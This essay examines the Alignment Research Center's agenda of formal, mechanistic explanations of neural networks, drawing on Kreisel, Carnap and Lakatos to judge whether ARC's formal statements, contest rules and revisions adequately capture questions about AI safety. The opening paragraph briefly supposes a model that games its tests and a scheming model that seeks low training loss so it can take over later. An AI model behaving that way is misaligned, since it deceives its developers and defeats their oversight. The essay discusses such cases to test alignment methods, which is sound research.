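Christiano's plans for testing a finished method seem to support the argument. Another commenter asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano answered that a model can behave in training exactly as an honest model would, but a loss based on mechanistic analysis would depend on how the model reasons, and therefore on what it would do outside training. He would still check such a loss against cases like a scheming model that wants a low loss so that it can take over later. Someone would have to think of those cases, as the breaker did in the old game.

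### When the formal question is the real question

Some formal questions are exactly the ones people want answered. If someone asks how often one chess program beats another from a given position, an accurate estimate answers the question, and nobody needs to argue that it captures some further goal.

Christiano orders ARC's work by how easily its questions can be defined. ARC now studies pure computations, where the meaning of a question is precise. It would then extend its methods to things people can observe, which he thinks are still straightforward to define. The "philosophically tangled part" comes last, when an estimator has to refer to hidden facts, such as whether the diamond is really there, for which nobody has a good definition.

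ARC also wrote one of its formal statements, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, to find out whether its belief in explanations is sound. It does not expect the conjecture to make any AI safer directly. Using the conjecture this way still requires the claim that circuits are a fair test of a belief about neural networks. So every formal statement relevant to alignment needs an adequacy claim, but in some cases much less depends on that claim.

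### Squeezing an informal notion

Testing whether a formalization is adequate does not always require hunting for counterexamples. The logician Georg Kreisel showed this with an argument he presented at a London conference in 1965 and published in 1967. Dean and Kurokawa (2021) describe the wider method behind it in *On the methodology of informal rigour*. Kreisel wanted to analyse everyday notions as precisely as possible, drop their doubtful properties, and draw conclusions from the evident ones. He compared the result to a "philosophical proof".

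Kreisel's best-known example concerns arguments in first-order logic, the logic of words such as "and", "not", "all" and "some". Informally, such an argument is valid if no reinterpretation of its other words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This definition is vague because it doesn't specify which collections of objects a reinterpretation may use. *Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) explains how Kreisel's reasoning still determines which arguments are valid.

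1. If a standard proof system can derive the conclusion from the premises, the argument is valid, because every rule of the system preserves truth.
2. If the argument is valid, no reinterpretation about the whole numbers makes the premises true and the conclusion false.
3. It is a theorem that whenever no such reinterpretation about whole numbers exists, the proof system can derive the conclusion.

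The argument "some cats are black, some cats are white, so some cats are both" is invalid because its premises are true and its conclusion is false when "cat" means a whole number, "black" means even and "white" means odd. The completeness theorem guarantees that every argument either fails in this way or has a derivation. The informal notion of validity lies between two exact notions, having a derivation and having no such counterexample. Since those two coincide, informal validity must coincide with them too.

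Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, objects that only part of such an argument is mathematics. Someone still has to affirm a relationship between the informal concept and the exact ones, which no theorem can establish. This is correct, but the first two steps are far easier to accept than the claim that validity equals derivability, and anyone who accepts them need not spend years looking for a counterexample.

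Smith points out that the informal notion must already be fairly sharp, which is a more serious limit. On the definition above, a contradiction implies everything, so "it is raining and it is not raining, therefore Paris is in France" is valid, though many people would hesitate to call it that. Logicians settle whether it counts as valid when they choose the informal definition, before the squeezing argument begins.

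A squeezing argument makes an informal notion precise by placing it between two formal notions and showing that they coincide. One informal notion ARC cares about is that of a reversible circuit having a reason for some property P. A short proof that a circuit has P is surely a reason for it, and a circuit can have a reason for P only if it has P. The squeeze would then require a short proof for every circuit with P, which would imply NP = coNP, and ARC's researchers don't believe that. The squeeze fails because ARC wants to count heuristic arguments as reasons even when no short proof exists.

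A method is clearly "mechanistic" if it never runs the network on an input and never generalizes from samples. An exact condition that every mechanistic method must meet is harder to state. Neyman's example of 100 tested inputs suggests that each input the estimator runs may shift its estimate by no more than that input's share of the average. Suppose, though, that only the first ten of a circuit's 100 input bits affect the output. One run then determines the output for 1/1,024 of all inputs. An estimator that uses this fact counts as mechanistic for ARC, but the suggested condition would wrongly exclude it.

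With catastrophes, developers could build a strict detector that flags only what everyone would call catastrophic, and a cautious one that flags anything that might be. The true rate would lie between the rates at which the two detectors flag outputs. If the strict detector flags one output in a trillion and the cautious one flags one in a thousand, the true rate could be anywhere in a range that spans a factor of a billion. Smith notes that vague words often have bounds like this. The cutoff for calling a man tall lies somewhere between five and seven feet, but knowing this doesn't help find the exact boundary.

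A developer deciding whether to release a model needs only the upper bound on how often catastrophes happen, though. If a detector that misses no catastrophes almost never fires, catastrophes are rare, whatever exactly counts as one. ARC does not yet know how to build a detector that is this cautious and still lets useful models work. People would also test the claim that it misses no catastrophes by looking for one it misses, so for now the relocation argument holds here.

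But the argument's conclusion may be less damaging than it sounds. Church's thesis is the claim that the informal notion of a function people can compute by following rules matches an exact definition from the 1930s. Smith writes that the support for it includes failed searches for counterexamples and the fact that several different attempts to sharpen the notion led to the same functions. Few people would conclude that the definition merely moved the dispute about computability. The stopping rule can be good enough when many people have applied it for decades and independent definitions agree, but ARC's statements are a few years old, and mostly one group has worked on them.

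### Replacing a notion instead of capturing it

Rudolf Carnap also attended the London conference, and the published discussion of Kreisel's paper compared Kreisel's method with Carnap's. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap had described "explication", the replacement of a vague notion by an exact one. He wanted the new notion to be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, to have exact rules, to be fruitful by allowing many general laws or theorems, and to be as simple as the other requirements permit.

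Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists introduced a narrower term because they could say much more that was true of all the animals it covered. Carnap did not think that excluding whales made the new term wrong. Because the old notion was vague, he held that people could ask only whether an explication was satisfactory, not whether it was strictly right or wrong.

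By Carnap's criteria, the no-coincidence conjecture is more exact than the matching sampling principle, but the principle has been more fruitful. The Alignment Research Center reported in 2025 that the goal of competing with sampling had led it to an algorithm for a geometric problem. The problem is to find the chance that a random point lies on the positive side of every one of many randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space. For two directions at right angles the chance is 1/4, and for two directions 60 degrees apart it is 1/3. With many directions, it depends on all the angles together.

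ARC's method approximates the region with a polynomial, which it updates as it adds each direction. The researchers extended the idea to estimating how often a random logical formula is true. They also began work on networks with one trained layer.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication can change the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. A developer who asks whether a model will betray its users might also feel that the subject has changed if the answer is how often one program makes another return 1. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that particular jobs need special tools.

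Whether a formal substitute for the original question is good enough depends on the decision. A researcher choosing what to work on next can use the substitute, because a wrong choice would waste only a few months of work, but someone deciding whether to release a powerful model needs an answer to the original question.

Carnap's tolerance of differences is also riskier in alignment than in zoology. Whales are unaffected when zoologists stop calling them fish. But if a detector's definition of catastrophe leaves out some real catastrophes, they can still happen, and developers who train against the detector may even favour models that cause them. A definition meant for safety can include harmless cases at some loss of usefulness, but it must not exclude harmful ones, however fruitful it is.

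### Revisions that teach something

ARC has revised its statements several times, and a critic might suspect that it will redefine its terms whenever a result is unwelcome. Imre Lakatos studied this problem in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue about the history of Leonhard Euler's formula for solid shapes. Euler noticed that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

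Then mathematicians found exceptions. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some defenders of the formula answered that this was not really a polyhedron, so the formula did not apply to it. Lakatos called this response monster-barring. It saves the formula, but the defenders learn nothing from it and have to repeat it for the next exception, such as a square picture frame with mitred corners, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

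A better response starts from the proof. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had argued for the formula by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. The picture frame and the hollow cube can't be flattened this way without tearing the surface. If the theorem states as a condition that the surface can be flattened this way, it explains why the formula fails for both shapes and also settles cases that nobody has mentioned yet.

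Lakatos's distinction suggests asking of any revision whether it identifies the assumption that failed and whether it decides cases other than the one that prompted it.

ARC's discarded circuit drafts do well on both. A verifier had satisfied one draft by running the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC asked why this had worked and found that, in a random circuit, violations of the chosen property would be common enough to notice. It replaced the property with one whose violations are too rare to find by sampling, which also defeats sampling verifiers that nobody had written. Barring verifiers that sample would have required defining "sampling" and then arguing over borderline cases.

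The next revision may be harder to judge. The Alignment Research Center would rewrite the conjecture if sampling made it trivial again. A refutation might make the center change direction, but only "assuming that we have not messed up the conjecture statement". Either a proof or a refutation could therefore lead to a rewrite, and people would have to decide whether the result told them something about explanations or only exposed a flaw in how the conjecture was stated.

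If someone refutes the conjecture with a strange family of circuits, ARC could save it by simply excluding that family, but this wouldn't explain why the conjecture failed. If ARC instead worked out what made the family inexplicable and showed that training can't produce that feature, it would have learned something about neural networks. ARC could commit now, before anyone has a refutation, to excluding counterexamples only on those grounds.

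The fix for the advice loophole in the matching sampling principle is also a good revision. ARC traced the fault to the assumption that one correct number shows understanding. Unlike monster-barring, which makes a claim easier to defend, the fix makes the principle harder to satisfy by requiring answers across many contexts.

But because "mechanistic" is undefined, monster-barring is possible without changing the text. If someone satisfies the principle with a learned predictor, ARC can reply that the method isn't mechanistic, and an outsider has no definition for checking whether ARC applies the word consistently.

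The contest shows both kinds of revision. AIcrowd told contestants that the best algorithms should be mechanistic, "but the leaderboard will decide". The leaderboard could settle this only if the contest measured computation properly, and ARC had warned at the start that contestants could hack the operation counter. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned calculations outside the counter and capped the time a program may spend outside it at 0.4 seconds per network. The assumption that time is a fair measure of computation had failed, and the new rule applies to every method, mechanistic or not.

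According to AIcrowd's *scoring model*, the leaderboard reports each entry's raw error as well as the score that determines its rank. Anyone who disagrees with how the score weighs accuracy against computation can see how much the weighting affects the ranking.

The organisers also switched to wider, shallower networks to help methods like cumulant propagation, and this change is more doubtful. It is close to what Lakatos recommended if the claim at stake is the theorem of Wu and colleagues, because their proof assumes a fixed number of layers and a growing width, which the Phase 1 networks fit poorly. But it is a retreat for the matching sampling principle, which covers every architecture. A mechanistic win in Phase 2 would leave the success of sampling in Phase 1 unexplained. In ARC's favour, it announced before the contest that it expected to change the network's size, and the Phase 1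 scores remain public.

ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set the separate prize for the best algorithmic contribution at $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. ARC awards it at its own discretion and says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. ARC thus acknowledges that the score does not measure everything it wants. Because the prize is separate, ARC can reward a promising idea without changing who won on accuracy.

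### What people gain from a narrower dispute

The best reply to the relocation argument is that formalization still requires judgement, but on fewer questions. In the old game, a critic could tell a failure story about any part of a proposal, from how a network generalizes to how people rate its videos. If developers had a proven estimator for a model, a critic could no longer object that the estimator might miss structure the proof covers. The critic would have to challenge a specific assumption, such as the choice of inputs or the catastrophe detector.

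Researchers can also reuse an adequacy claim across proposals. If 50 researchers each propose an encryption scheme, they can argue once about what security means and then check 50 proofs. Under the 2021 rule, they would need to search for failure stories separately for each scheme. When cryptographers found semantic security too weak, they strengthened one definition, and every later scheme could use it.

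Formal statements also let outsiders contribute. Rohin Shah could not reproduce the intuitions that Christiano used to judge failure stories, even after discussing them with him. Chen, Li and Xun found the error in the debate theorem without relying on their colleagues' intuitions. Contestants who had never worked at ARC measured how quickly its estimates worsen with depth, and nobody had to judge whether their results were plausible.

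Each repair may reveal a further ambiguity and move the dispute again, but this need not go on forever. Kreisel observed that the first look at a traditional notion nearly always turns up unexpected ambiguities, and that the shock leads people to expect an endless chain of them. In the cases he had studied, a few basic distinctions were enough to resolve the ambiguities. All of those cases came from logic and mathematics, so they give more hope for formalizing "mechanistic" than for formalizing "catastrophe".

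The commenter who described the recurring move would say that the narrower dispute contains all the difficulty. On this view, formal methods restrict the world until a property can be specified, and the restriction removes the parts people care about most. If so, ARC could succeed at everything it has formalized and still be far from its goal. Christiano still expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. If he is right, the formal part is where the agenda will probably fail, and people should be able to see it fail.

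### What would count as failure

Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of meeting its ambitious goals. To meet them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend its methods to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to make estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. He called this a "falsifiable technical bet" in August 2026 and thought ARC might well recognise a failure within 6–12 months, a period that ends between February and August 2027.

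ARC could therefore fail without knowing it by August 2027. Suppose "significant" means 50%. Of every 100 possible futures, ARC would succeed in 10, recognise its failure by that date in 45, and fail without yet knowing it in another 45. If ARC has not announced a failure by then, the chance of success rises only from 10% to about 18% (10 in 55), so the lack of an announcement would be weak evidence for the agenda.

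Christiano has said that ARC is prepared to drop a method if it doesn't scale as well as the training process itself. But ARC could drop one method after another without concluding that the agenda had failed. He also said that explaining the AlgZoo models, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone. He considers it obvious that ARC hasn't done this yet, because it has a fairly precise sense of what "explain" means.

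A claim in the same discussion shows how that precision helps. A commenter posted an AI-written summary of a tool that supposedly explains the 432-parameter model, which ARC could describe only in part. The tool's code was private, but according to the summary, the tool calculates the model's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly matching the measured accuracy.

The perfect match is suspicious. Measured accuracy comes from random inputs, so it contains random error, typically about 0.0002 with a million inputs. Making the sixth decimal place reliable would take tens of billions. A figure calculated independently from the weights should therefore differ slightly from the measured one. An exact match would be expected if both numbers came from the same sample, for example because the tool had sorted the model's observed mistakes into categories and added them up again.

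Anyone with the code could run ARC's proposed test on noisy copies of the model and compare the tool's error with that of sampling, without having to decide whether the tool "understands" the network. People might still disagree about whether the tool is mechanistic, but a tool that did worse than sampling would fail under any definition of "mechanistic".

The failure of the whole agenda is harder to recognise, because somebody has to decide when capable people, with a lot of help from AI, have tried hard enough to produce an estimator and should stop building. Researchers needed a similar judgment in 2021, when they were to stop attacking a proposal once serious effort had produced no failure story.

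Both rules depend on a judgement about effort, but they differ in what people look for. Two careful researchers could disagree for years about whether a failure story was plausible. If someone produces an estimator that beats sampling on the 432-parameter model, both researchers can measure its error and how much compute it uses.

For now, ARC itself would make the judgement about effort. Its researchers know the work best, but they also chose the agenda, and the post that announced the bet was partly a recruitment notice. Christiano did not say what result, or lack of results, would lead ARC to abandon the agenda. ARC could let others check his claim by naming a network, a computing budget and a date in advance.
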